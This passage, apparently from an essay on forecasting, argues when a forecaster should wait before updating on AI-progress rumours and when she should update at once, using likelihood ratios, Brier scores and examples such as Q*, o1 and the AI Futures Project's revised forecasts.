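A waiting period makes sense for weak evidence that will soon improve, but it is a mistake when strong evidence arrives from a source she already trusts. People tend to underreact to such evidence anyway, and a delay gives them time to explain it away. If a result with a likelihood ratio of 20 should take her from 25% to 87%, staying at 25% until the next review would worsen her expected Brier score by about 0.77, more than fifty times the penalty for not updating on the anonymous post.

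Waiting also makes little sense when no confirmation is coming. Ten months passed between the reports about Q* and the release of o1, and labs never confirm most rumours. Once the two weeks are over, she should update by whatever small ratio the leak deserves, since otherwise the waiting period becomes a habit of ignoring leaks.

Some decisions can't wait for better evidence. Suppose a foundation must decide by Friday whether to fund a four-year project that would be pointless if AI took over AI research next year. Its staff need the best probability they can estimate by then, taking rumours into account, even if they would rather not publish it. They can keep an unofficial forecast for such decisions and an official one, updated more slowly, for readers, provided they label both clearly.

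A forecaster who finds an error in her reasoning should correct it the same day, because there is no further news to wait for. The same applies if one report removes the main assumption behind her dates. The AI Futures Project published its new forecasts five days after METR's report on Anthropic. Had it waited for more evidence, people would have kept quoting dates that its own forecasters no longer believed.
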